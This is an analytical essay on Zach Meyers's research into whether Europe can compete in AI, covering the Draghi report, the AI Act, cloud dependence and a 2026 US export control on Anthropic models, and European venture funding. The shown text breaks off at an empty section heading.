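# Zach Meyers on whether Europe can compete in AI: investment, regulation and the Draghi report

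## Zach Meyers, the Draghi report and the EU's AI rules

Zach Meyers is director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, and a non-resident associate fellow at the Centre for European Reform (CER). Since 2023 he has written a series of papers on whether the European Union can benefit from artificial intelligence (AI) and compete with the United States and China. He thinks Europe can raise its productivity by using AI throughout its economy and can lead in parts of the AI industry, but that it will not achieve either by copying the American or Chinese AI sector.

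Meyers (2025), in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, calls this a "third way". He expects Europeans to reject the degree of inequality that American deregulation brings. The EU also lacks the budget to copy China, which spends heavily on technological independence. He adds that growth in China's total factor productivity (the growth that extra labour and capital do not account for) fell from above 4 per cent in the 2000s to below 2 per cent after the pandemic, though many factors besides industrial policy slowed China in those years. He wants the EU to extend the leads it already has. One is in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, where the Dutch firm ASML leads the world. Another is in AI for factories, since European firms have more than half the world market in industrial automation. Other countries would then depend on Europe as Europe depends on them. The Tony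 Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* also advises against copying either power.

### Career, writings and funding

Meyers trained in law at the University of Melbourne and spent more than ten years as a competition and regulatory lawyer in Australia, the US and the UK, according to his Centre for European Reform (CER) biography. He joined the CER in 2021, became its assistant director, and moved to CERRE in 2025.

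Meyers's first long paper on AI, *How Europe can make the most of AI* (Meyers and Springford, 2023), came out in September 2023. It told governments to concentrate on getting businesses to use the technology and not to worry that most of the models were American. It dismissed talk of human extinction and described AI as "no more than an advanced form of autocomplete". That description has dated badly, but the advice did not depend on it, because the paper treated AI's economic effect as something that could only be guessed at until the technology was more widely used.

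Meyers then turned to the EU's new AI law, which he presented in *Implementing the AI Act* in December 2024 as the Commission's first test of whether it could regulate better (Meyers, 2024). In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, published in Intereconomics in June 2025, he wrote that passing this test would require authorities to apply the law proportionately, predictably and in the same way in every member state (Meyers, 2025). His IE University paper of November 2025, quoted above, is his broadest treatment and covers pensions, labour law and regulation.

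In January, Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli (2026) published *Charting a European path to competitiveness*, a CERRE report that brought together papers on digital technology, EU institutions and digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run and regulate its digital services without foreign coercion. In July, in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Meyers (2026) assessed a set of Commission proposals centred on cloud computing and found them better at limiting risk than at building strength. By then, dependence on foreign suppliers had become one of his main subjects, though it had hardly troubled him in 2023.

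CERRE's money comes largely from organisations with a stake in what it studies. Membership fees made up 46 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and contributions to research projects made up the rest, according to its *Policy on Transparency and Independence*. The January 2026 report lists eight members that gave support or input: Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Booking.com, the broadcaster Mediaset, and the Irish and Greek telecoms regulators. It also includes a declaration of strict academic independence and states that the eight bear no responsibility for its contents. Sponsors may comment on drafts, and the authors must consider the comments but need not accept them. Members can also propose research topics and sit on steering committees, according to CERRE's *Shaping policy and regulation for competitive and green democracies* (2026), which is aimed at prospective members. If funders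 influence the research, they probably do so more by helping to choose the topics than by changing the drafts.

Meyers has links to the industry besides CERRE. IE University's *Europe Can Advance Productivity and Economic Growth* discloses that the university runs the programme behind the November 2025 paper in partnership with Microsoft. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among those listed on the Centre for European Reform's *Corporate members* page. Advice to adopt AI regardless of where it comes from suits the companies that sell it. But Meyers also wants to keep the AI Act and have a single European regulator enforce the EU's digital laws. The same companies would then face a stronger regulator, although large firms may also prefer one regulator to 27.

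### The Draghi report

Since late 2024, Meyers has taken much of his framework from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. At the Commission's request, Draghi wrote a report on the EU's competitiveness and presented it in September 2024. *The Future of European Competitiveness Part A* (2024) sets out the report's strategy, and a second part covers individual sectors and policies.

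Draghi starts from the gap in income per head between the EU and the US, and attributes about 70 per cent of it to lower productivity in the EU. Europe's workforce is shrinking, so it cannot grow by adding workers. He dates the divergence to the mid-1990s, when some American companies built the internet industry and others used its products, while European companies did less of both. Excluding the technology sector, he notes, productivity grew about as fast in Europe as in the US over the past twenty years.

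Meyers has explained Europe's productivity gap with the United States in two ways. In December 2024 he wrote that the size of the American technology sector alone largely explains the gap. Six months later, citing Draghi, he attributed it largely to how quickly Americans adopt new technology across the whole economy. The first explanation implies that Europe needs more technology companies, and the second that it needs more customers for technology. Draghi wanted both, but his figures fit the first explanation better. By November 2025 Meyers had combined the two, citing an ECB estimate that high-tech sectors account for two-thirds of the gap and adding that American firms outside technology have also pulled ahead since 2014.

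In *The Draghi report, two years on*, written for Spain's central bank, Díez Catalán (2026) summarises Draghi's three objectives: to close the innovation gap with the US and China, to decarbonise the economy, and to reduce dependence on other countries, all without giving up the European social model. Draghi is gloomy about Europe's position in developing AI models but more hopeful about how it could use AI. By his count, about 70 per cent of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, had come from the US since 2017. He proposed opening more of the EU's public supercomputing capacity to AI companies. He also proposed a plan to develop AI for industries including cars, energy and pharmaceuticals, with firms pooling their data.

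Draghi estimated that all this would require an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4–5 per cent of EU GDP, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*. Díez Catalán reports that later estimates, which include defence, reach €1.2 trillion. Most of the money would have to be private, so Draghi wants a single market for capital with one securities supervisor. He also wants the EU to keep borrowing jointly. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported his argument that a common European bond would pay for shared projects and make it easier to unify capital markets. When asked about new sources of money, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen did not take up the idea of common debt.

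Draghi counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports his complaint that rules pile up, raise the cost of compliance and keep new firms out of markets. He would simplify the rules, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and offer innovative firms one EU-wide legal form. He would also let companies in some sectors merge more easily to gain scale. Meyers disagrees with him about mergers because he expects breakthroughs to come from challengers more often than from established firms.

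Meyers also draws on a 2024 report to the EU's governments on the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. The single market is meant to let goods, services, capital and people move among member states as they would within one country. Letta recommended creating an EU-wide savings product, adding an optional "28th regime" of company law alongside the 27 national ones, and cleaning up redundant and inconsistent rules before debating what regulation is for.

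Estimates of how much of Draghi's programme the EU has carried out vary by source. In September 2025 the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a think tank, found that 43 of 383 recommendations, or 11 per cent, had been fully implemented. The Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO) used that count in the title of its *Handlungsdruck wächst* (2025). Another 20 per cent were partly in place, 46 per cent in progress and more than 22 per cent untouched, according to Arab News' *EU yet to fully commit to Draghi's landmark report*. By July 2026 EPIC's data, as Díez Catalán presents them, showed 16 per cent fully implemented, 26 per cent partly implemented and 42 per cent in progress.

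The newest count, from September 2026, comes from a tracker by the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, a group that promotes breakthrough technology. *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (Vasques, 2026) gives the results as 26 per cent implementation overall, 25 per cent in the group of policies that contains AI, and none of thirty key policies fully executed. Institut Montaigne (2026), a French think tank that splits the Draghi report into more than 550 recommendations, arrived at 30 per cent. The two totals use different lists and different scoring, so they do not form a trend. EPIC's own two readings can be compared with each other, and they show full implementation rising by five percentage points in ten months.

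The easier reforms have come first. Institut Montaigne found that two-thirds of the progress it recorded was within the Commission's own powers, while only 3 per cent of the reforms that need both the Parliament and the member states were complete. Díez Catalán finds that 53 per cent of a list of 176 proposals require no new public investment, so lack of money explains less of the delay than one might expect. Meyers and his CERRE co-authors trace the delay to the EU's institutions, noting that many of these reforms have been on the agenda for decades. In March 2026 national leaders set an end-of-year deadline for key items, including capital markets reform and the new company form.

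### The AI Act as passed in 2024

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do, and most face few duties or none. The duties fall mainly on providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it in their work.

| Category | Example | What the Act requires | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation | A ban | 2 February 2025 |
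| General-purpose AI models | The models behind ChatGPT | Documentation; more for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | Software that grades students | Risk management and a conformity assessment | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | A safety component in a machine | The same | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | Telling users that they face an AI; marking generated content | 2 August 2026 |
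| All other systems | Stock control | No specific duties | – |

The high-risk category carries the heaviest obligations, but they are flexible. A provider must deal with risks that it can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". It can choose its own method or follow a harmonised standard from one of Europe's standards bodies, in which case regulators presume that it complies. In the Intereconomics article, Meyers approves of this design because industry helps to write the standards and knows the cheapest way to reach a given result. However, he considers the categories crude. For instance, all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk, however useful or harmless a particular program may be.

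Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose AI models late, after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. These models can serve many tasks and be built into many products. Every provider must give information about how its model works and what data went into it, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate that risk and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission had a code of practice drawn up with help from nearly a thousand participants. It was published on 10 July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the rules.

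The Commission and the member states share enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, although Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* notes that the Commission could not enforce those rules for the first year. Member states supervise the systems built on those models. Each must name one or more market surveillance authorities to police systems already on sale, and a notifying authority that plays a part in conformity assessment. Where a sector such as finance or toys already has a supervisor, the Act presumes that the same body will take on AI. An AI Board of national representatives tries to keep interpretations consistent. The Commission can also add new uses to the high-risk list and change the criteria for systemic risk, so a product's legal position may change after its maker has paid to develop it.

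The two high-risk dates in the table have changed. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Europe, the United States and China in 2026

The strongest public AI models at the end of 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but are some months behind the American leaders. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral of France, trails both. The US produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three, according to a speech by Draghi reported in Particle News' *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind* (2025).

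Counting models favours companies that release often, but Europe is also behind on investment. Meyers says European firms receive only 6 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups. Writing in Intereconomics in 2025, Finger found that the ten largest American AI companies had about 19 times the market value of Europe's ten largest. The EU's €200 billion plan for AI capacity and development relies heavily on private money and will struggle to match what the US and China are each spending. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo concludes that Europe should not join that spending race at all, and adds that energy costs two to three times as much in Europe as in America.

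Energy matters because AI runs in data centres. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?*, current plans would add about 13 gigawatts, leaving the EU almost 30 per cent short of that goal, and five countries hold around half of existing capacity. Europeans also rent much of their computing power from American companies. Meyers reported in July 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the share of European providers has fallen from nearly 30 per cent in 2017 to about half that.

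## Using AI or building it: adoption and dependence on foreign technology

Meyers's advice that Europe should put using AI ahead of building it rests on four premises:

1. Most of the difference in growth between the EU and the US comes from productivity.
2. Productivity rises when many firms use a technology, whoever invented it.
3. Europe lags most in services, which make up about 70 per cent of its economy.
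4. Competition among the companies that make AI models will keep prices fair for the firms that use them.

If all four hold, helping European firms to use foreign models will raise growth sooner than building European ones.

### The evidence for putting adoption first

In his paper for the January 2026 collection by Meyers and colleagues, Meyers argues that most of the gap between Europe and America is in output per hour worked, which governments can still hope to change. He attributes part of the gap to America's younger workforce and part to European governments' choices, such as limiting immigration and holding back on fiscal stimulus. He sees little appetite for reversing those choices.

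Meyers and Springford use history to argue that users of a technology can gain more than its inventors. In the late nineteenth century, the US concentrated on applying European inventions in its own industry and grew quickly. Britain today is strong in basic research, but its productivity has been flat for years because its businesses have not invested in existing technology.

Europe as a whole had a similar experience with computers and the internet. Between 1995 and 2005, productivity in services grew by 3.2 per cent a year in the US and 0.9 per cent in Europe. Over ten years that compounds to about 37 per cent against 9 per cent. Meyers attributes much of the difference to how readily American firms took up software. He also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that European companies tend to adopt new technology 10 to 15 years after American ones. These figures show that Europe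 can fall behind in this way, but they describe an earlier wave of technology, so they don't show that it will do so with AI.

Meyers's case for adoption depends on a point he adds to Draghi's account: American firms outside the technology sector have also pulled ahead of European ones. He attributes this to their greater use of technology and heavier spending on research. Within the technology sector, listed American firms raised their productivity by about 40 per cent in twenty years, while their European counterparts stagnated. If that sector accounted for the whole gap, faster adoption elsewhere would do little to close it.

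But slow adoption explains only part of the gap outside technology. By Meyers's account, American and European output per hour diverged most in 2001–05, again after the financial crisis of 2008–09, and again after the pandemic. Software can explain the first divergence. He attributes the other two largely to how easily American workers and capital leave failing firms, which labour and insolvency rules make harder in Europe.

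The argument emphasises services because European manufacturers already use industrial technology well and are often close to the frontier, so they have less catching up to do than service firms. AI also suits office work such as drafting, accounting and programming, where European firms have invested too little in technology for decades.

The share of European firms using AI has risen quickly since 2021, when, according to Meyers and Springford, 8 per cent of EU businesses used it in any form. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure at 13.48 per cent in its January 2025 data and at 20 per cent for 2025, counting firms with at least ten employees. Meyers and Springford had suggested that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because most firms can use it without building new infrastructure.

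However, these figures count a firm that uses AI to translate an occasional email the same as one that has reorganised its accounts department around it. In another paper published by Meyers and colleagues, Antonio Manganelli finds that Europe is broadly in line with other major economies in taking up digital services but lags in building cloud computing and AI deeply into how companies work. European firms also get less productivity from their spending on information technology, largely because they are smaller and invest less in skills, software and reorganisation. Europe could therefore match the American adoption rate and still have much of its productivity gap.

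The gains may also take a long time to appear anywhere. The first personal computer went on sale in 1971, but business computing did not visibly raise American productivity growth until 1995. In November 2025 Meyers cited a study in which only a minority of companies' uses of generative AI delivered meaningful value. He thought this was normal for a technology with so many possible uses, because firms need time to experiment and few succeed.

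### Competition among AI models

Adoption would do less for Europe if one or two companies controlled the best models and kept most of the gains, as Meyers and Springford believe some large firms do in other digital markets. In 2023 they saw reasons to expect more competition in AI. Developers could train models largely on public data. More than 70 per cent of the data behind Meta's LLaMA, for example, came from Wikipedia and text collected from the internet. Training costs were falling by roughly 60 per cent a year, and Stanford researchers had built a language model on top of LLaMA for $600. Skilled staff kept leaving large companies for start-ups. The biggest obstacle was a shortage of specialised chips, which developers depended on Nvidia to supply. Meyers and Springford thought it too early to say how much competition would last.

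A year later, in *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI*, Meyers (2024) was more concerned that an early leader might become impossible to dislodge. He noted that Britain's competition authority had counted 330 foundation models, but that large technology companies had supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that small AI firms raised in 2023. He thought regulators had little chance of keeping these companies out of AI and should concentrate on making them compete with each other. Microsoft was already using AI to challenge Google in search. Meta, Apple and Nvidia had no large cloud businesses, so they had good reason to stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from controlling the sector.

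In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (2025), Meyers and Marc Bourreau, an economist at Telecom Paris, found that competition was "thriving" and advised authorities to be cautious about intervening before any harm appeared. They pointed to the Chinese firm DeepSeek as proof that an unknown entrant could still produce a radical innovation. They also wanted users to be able to carry their history from one AI service to another, so that switching would stay easy. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, and both stand to gain from regulators' restraint.

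One of their arguments is weak. AI companies were mostly losing money, and Meyers and Bourreau took this as a possible sign of vigorous competition, because firms often sell below cost to create a new market. In 2023 Meyers had treated similar losses as a warning, because only companies with very patient backers can survive them. By November 2025 he was again warning that only a few model providers might last.

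So far, the 2026 market has favoured the optimistic view. Anthropic, which Meyers listed among the newcomers in 2023, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A start-up could therefore still reach the top. European businesses can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese open-weight models as a fallback, so no single company can dictate the price. But price competition does not protect these businesses from government action, and all three leading companies are subject to the US government.

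### How Meyers sees the risks of AI

Governments are more likely to restrict a technology they think is dangerous, but in 2023 Meyers dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction and compared it to autocomplete. He was responding to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who had just raised the risk in her annual State of the Union speech. Meyers and Springford took more ordinary risks seriously, including job losses, bias, disinformation and weaker cybersecurity, but believed that existing laws already covered many of them.

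By November 2025 Meyers expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to need more regulation. Agents can learn from experience, enter into contracts and steer people's choices, and he thought this would strain laws from consumer protection to competition. He was still concerned with how AI might treat customers and distort markets.

Models can now do far more than the comparison with autocomplete suggests. They work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In June 2026 American officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and use them to cause harm. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Meyers dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction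 because he thought the technology was too simple. These developments remove that reason, though they don't prove that AI could cause extinction.

### The American access ban of June 2026

Meyers and Springford argued in 2023 that the models' American origin did not matter for productivity, but that foreign suppliers could become a problem if too many were in one country, especially a geopolitical rival. The US was then developing 73 per cent of large models, but Meyers and Springford took comfort in the number of alternatives from elsewhere, including Israel, South Korea and Europe.

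By the January 2026 collection, Meyers was considering a possible "kill switch", an American order to cut Europeans off from cloud services. He thought it unlikely, because it would permanently damage trust in America's largest technology companies, but potentially too harmful to ignore. With AI models, he worried more about their values than about losing access to them, and he expected rules such as the AI Act to keep foreign models in line with European values.

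On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

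Meyers (2026) responded in July in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, calling Europe's reliance on technology under American control "increasingly naïve". In a longer analysis on 7 July, Meyers wrote that the US had "just prohibited" Anthropic from giving foreigners access, but the US had lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 had returned worldwide the next day.

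Under the US government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change, Sobhan reports. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned more slowly. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use it. Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its international partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

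The ban was milder than Meyers's July articles suggest. It lasted less than three weeks, covered two models from one company and shut out Americans as well. Europeans could still use older models or those of other developers. But OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, so switching from one American supplier to another may not help much. Meyers had also drawn some reassurance from American companies' desire to sell in Europe, but Anthropic wanted to sell there too and the US government stopped it.

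None of this is a good reason for most firms to put off using AI. A company that waits for a European model of the same quality loses productivity now to avoid an interruption that may never happen. If it uses a foreign model instead, it can limit the damage from an interruption by keeping a second supplier ready. The risk is much harder to accept for a power grid or a hospital that could not run without a particular model.

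### Four options for digital sovereignty

Meyers wants policymakers to name the threat that worries them and estimate its likelihood and cost before choosing a remedy. His paper in the collection by Meyers and colleagues compares four.

The most ambitious proposal is a complete European "stack", with European suppliers for everything from networks and data centres to operating systems, AI models and software. Even its supporters estimate that it would cost €300 billion. The Commission has proposed about €55 billion for digital leadership in its planned European Competitiveness Fund, and Meyers expects member states to reduce that. He also doubts that such a stack is possible, because supply chains are global. Even ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, over half of them outside Europe. GAIA-X, a European project to connect smaller cloud providers through common standards, has struggled to get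 its members to agree. European providers would also lack the capacity to take in many customers suddenly cut off from American services, so to be safe, customers would have to switch in advance, whatever the price or quality.

A cheaper course is to develop European alternatives only for the most sensitive services, such as cloud storage for national security data. Meyers would do this only if the existing supplier is untrustworthy or the dependence is one-sided, safeguards from foreign firms are not enough, and Europe could make a workable product. Even then, he is wary of the cost. Excluding "high-risk" equipment makers from European telecoms networks reportedly cost about €45 billion in productivity growth, even though Europe had Nokia and Ericsson to replace them. Protecting a few services would also leave many other weak points in the chain.

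The EU could instead use regulation to make foreign services safer. It could require providers to keep data in Europe, encrypt it so that they cannot read it, and give European partners the source code needed to keep a service running. This approach fits best with rapid adoption, because customers can keep using the products they prefer. But a contract might not override an American law, and this kind of encryption does not protect data in applications that run in the cloud. The handover also seems unlikely to work for the most advanced AI models, because an export control like the one imposed in June would probably prohibit an American company from giving a model to a European partner.

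Meyers prefers the strategy behind his "third way", which is to make other countries depend more on Europe. He would extend Europe's leads in lithography and industrial AI and pursue new ones in fields that no country yet dominates, such as quantum computing and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. He takes ASML's investment in Mistral as a sign that European AI firms will do better in industry than in mass-market chatbots. He would still combine this approach with some targeted alternatives and some regulation.

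This strategy would probably do more for growth than the other three, but it protects Europe less than it seems to. Meyers concedes that a halt to ASML's sales would not hurt as sharply or immediately as a halt to cloud services. The EU has also been reluctant to use its leverage. In 2025 it accepted new American tariffs without using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. And governments often back the wrong technology. The EU put much faith in "edge computing", which places servers close to their users, but commercial demand has been weak.

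Meyers expects adopting AI to bring the largest productivity gains in services, but most of the strengths he wants Europe to build on are in manufacturing. Success in industrial AI could therefore give Europe more bargaining power but do little for the productivity of its law firms, shops and banks.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of 2026 relies mostly on regulation, with a small protected market for European suppliers. Its central measure is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which in July 2026 still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

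Under CADA, national governments would assess the risk that a foreign power could disrupt the cloud services they use or gain access to their data. They would then give each government activity an "assurance level". At the basic level, a provider would have to store and process data in the EU. At higher levels, providers would have to be increasingly independent of foreign countries, and only European providers would qualify for the strictest. Companies from "trusted" countries could qualify for at least some levels, and Meyers expects the US to be among those countries. The Commission estimates that the rules would close between 1 and 10 per cent of government cloud contracts to non-EU firms.

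Meyers doubts that this would do much for European cloud companies. The Commission recently bought €180 million worth of "sovereign" cloud services, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with large American providers. Governments might also favour their own national providers, which would keep any European company from growing large enough to compete. To win the most sensitive contracts, providers would have to show that no foreign company or country controls the development of any of their software components, which few could do without a great deal of work. Outside the reserved contracts, large American companies might find the rules easier to meet than their smaller European rivals.

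EuroStack, a group of European technology executives, wants a more ambitious industrial policy. It is increasingly concerned with how much of the profit from digital technology goes to European firms, investors and workers. By that standard CADA offers little, since it leaves at least 90 per cent of government cloud contracts open to foreign companies. Meyers agrees that the effect would be modest, but he approves of starting with public purchasing. Forcing private firms to buy European products that are often weaker or more expensive would make those firms less competitive, and would rely on the suppliers eventually improving enough to make up for the loss.

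CADA would have done little to help Europeans in June 2026. Meyers finds it unclear how its rules would apply to AI, and the package contains little new money for European AI developers. A government that lost access to the best American models would still have no European model of the same quality to use.

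## Capital, computing power, skills and the growth of firms

Meyers blames Europe's shortage of AI companies, and part of its slowness in using AI, on how its firms raise money and how hard it is for them to grow or close. The EU spends 2.13 per cent of its GDP on research and development, compared with 3.45 per cent in the US and 2.58 per cent in China. Governments in the EU and the US spend similar shares, so the gap between them comes mostly from companies. European companies also do much of their research in established industries such as cars and chemicals, and Meyers and colleagues find that they get less productivity growth from their research.

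### Why bank loans suit AI badly

A bank can lose its whole loan if a borrower fails, but earns only interest if the borrower succeeds, however large the profit. It therefore prefers companies that are likely to repay soon and can pledge something it could sell if they don't, as a haulage firm can pledge its lorries. An insurer that reorganises its claims department around AI has spent its money on staff time, data and software, which a bank could hardly resell, and cannot say when the project will pay off. A start-up also has no record of earnings. Investors who buy shares can accept these risks because one big success can make up for many failures.

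Meyers reports that loans provide 89 per cent of companies' financing in Europe and 25 per cent in the US. These figures probably cover only borrowing, since otherwise shares and retained profits would supply just 11 per cent of European firms' money. The European Investment Bank's *Investment Report 2024* (2024) supports the general point. Its survey of firms suggests that a shortage of private equity, venture capital and listed shares holds back spending on innovation, digitalisation and intangible assets.

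But most firms that adopt AI will never look for venture capital. An accountancy practice with 20 staff can pay for subscriptions and training out of its income. More risk capital would mainly help companies that build AI products or want to expand quickly with them, so it would do more for Europe's AI industry than for the wide adoption that Meyers prioritises.

Europeans save enough to provide more of this capital, but EU households keep 31 per cent of their savings in cash or bank deposits, against 12 per cent in the US. *Financing Innovative Ventures in Europe* (Kukies and Noyer, 2026), a report for the French and German finance ministers, gives almost the same figure for Europe. It adds that euro area households save about 15 per cent of their income, compared with about 5 per cent for Americans.

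### How much pension funds invest

Pension funds can wait decades for a return, so they are a natural source of risk capital. EU pension funds have €2.7 trillion, and Meyers reports that they invested 0.024 per cent of it, about €650 million, in European venture capital, which buys stakes in young companies. One per cent would be €27 billion, about 40 times as much.

But the two amounts are not comparable. Meyers took the percentage from the EIB's *The scale-up gap* (2024), which took it from *State of European Tech 2023* by the venture capital firm Atomico. Atomico divided the money that pension funds committed to venture funds in 2022 by everything the pension funds owned. The €650 million is therefore roughly one year's new money, while the €27 billion would be a total holding built up over many years.

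Pensions for Purpose's *Venture & growth capital in Europe* (2025) offers a better starting point. It reports that European pension funds allocate roughly 0.12 per cent of their assets to venture and growth capital, which would be a little over €3 billion of the EU's €2.7 trillion. Reaching 1 per cent would take about €24 billion more. Spread over ten years, that would add about €2.4 billion a year to European venture investment, which was €15 billion in 2023. An increase of about a sixth would be useful, but hardly the "game-changer" Meyers hopes for.

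Elsewhere in the same paper, Meyers writes that European pension funds put 0.01 per cent of their capital into venture and American funds around 10 per cent, a thousandfold difference. The European figure is consistent with Atomico's 0.024 per cent, which leaves out British pension assets and would halve if they were included. The American figure seems to cover much more than venture capital. EBAN, an association of early-stage investors, gives "over 10%" as the share that American pension funds hold in private assets of all kinds. Kukies and Noyer report that American state and local pension plans have 13.7 per cent in private equity, of which venture capital is only a part.

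The true gap is hard to measure. Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico's State of European Tech report* (2025) says that European pension funds lag American ones by a factor of three, and that matching American levels could bring in an extra $210 billion over ten years. But tripling the $1 billion that European funds committed in 2024 would add only about a tenth of that. Still, the gap must be large. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has $8.73 billion in venture capital, according to S&P Global (2026). That is roughly twice what the Pensions for Purpose percentage implies for all of Europe's pension funds together.

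### National markets before a European one

Most of the European debate is about capital markets union, the plan to join the 27 national markets into one. Meyers supports it but thinks deeper national markets are more urgent. Joining small markets does not create new savings, and each government can reform its own pensions without waiting for the other 26. Once there is more money to invest, a single market would help it reach the best projects across Europe. Banks make about 75 per cent of their loans in their home countries. Foreign investors may follow domestic ones, since they look for reliable local partners, according to Eurofi's *Innovation and medium to long term financing* (2026).

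But most EU countries have little pension money to redirect. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands hold 60 per cent of the EU's pension assets. Kukies and Noyer put pension assets at 204 per cent of GDP in Denmark, 12.9 per cent in France and 6.4 per cent in Germany, where current workers' contributions pay for most pensions. New investment rules would therefore release little money in Germany. It would first have to build up the savings, and its workers would have to save for themselves while still paying for today's pensioners. Kukies and Noyer recommend learning from Sweden, where 2.5 per cent of each worker's income goes into investment funds as part of the national pension. Because such reforms take time, they look to insurers for money sooner.

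Meyers also wants governments to lift legal limits on what pension funds can buy, but this may not change much. Most European countries set no explicit caps, and regulation is not the main reason funds avoid venture capital, according to European Pensions' *European pension funds laying the groundwork for VC surge*. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports one industry representative's view that many funds hold no venture capital out of inertia. He favoured removing obstacles to allocations of 1 or 2 per cent but opposed making them compulsory.

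Pensioners would bear the risk if these investments failed. Venture funds tie money up for years, and 43 per cent of the investors in Atomico's 2025 survey said that a lack of buyers for young companies kept them from investing more. Atomico (2026) puts the ten-year return on European venture capital at 17.2 per cent a year, against 7.8 per cent for European listed shares. But Atomico has an interest in attracting pension money, and such returns include estimated values for companies that investors have not yet sold. Keeping the allocation small limits the risk, since a pension fund with 1 per cent of its assets in venture capital would lose 0.5 per cent of its total if half of that investment were lost.

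More saving in Europe might also finance American companies. Kukies and Noyer find that European savers are keen to buy American shares, although retirement savings tend to favour the home market. American pension funds already profit from European start-ups. According to Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025), they own 8 per cent of PlanRadar, an Austrian company valued at $400 million, while German and Austrian pension funds own 0.2 per cent.

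Successful companies often leave, too. In Atomico's survey, 57 per cent of founders who had moved their headquarters abroad went to the US, and about half of all those who moved did so mainly for funding. Europe has few investors who can finance companies that need very large sums. The EIB found that between 2013 and 2023 the US had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, while the EU had 11. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *One fund to scale them all*, the EU is setting up a €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund to fill some of this gap, with €4 billion to come from private investors.

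### Computing power

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan allocates €20 billion to "AI factories" and "AI gigafactories", centres with the computing power to develop advanced models. Meyers doubts that this will let Europe catch up with the leading developers, who have far more capital. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, well over the total for the European plan. Mistral's €1.7 billion round that September was Europe's largest so far that year.

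Earlier attempts at digital industrial policy also give him little confidence. The EU set out to make 20 per cent of the world's chips, but the January 2026 collection cites an estimate that it will only keep its present 8 per cent share. Europe may also need fewer giant computing centres if companies come to prefer small, specialised models or ones that run on their own devices.

In 2023 Meyers and Springford thought that falling training costs and better small models might reduce the need for computing power. If costs fell by 60 per cent a year, the rate they cited, a model that cost €10 million to train would cost €1.6 million two years later. They were right that a given level of ability would become much cheaper. But the leading developers have used the savings to build more capable models, and their need for computing power and money has grown. In January 2026 Kukies and Noyer described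 financing needs as "rising sharply" with the growth of AI.

This supports Meyers's advice to put adoption first. A firm that needs only last year's level of AI performance can buy it cheaply, while a European developer that wants to match the leaders faces rising costs. Gigafactories would help that developer only if it could use much of their capacity at once, which would leave less for everyone else. They would be easier to justify as places to run models and adapt them for European industry.

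### Skills and immigration

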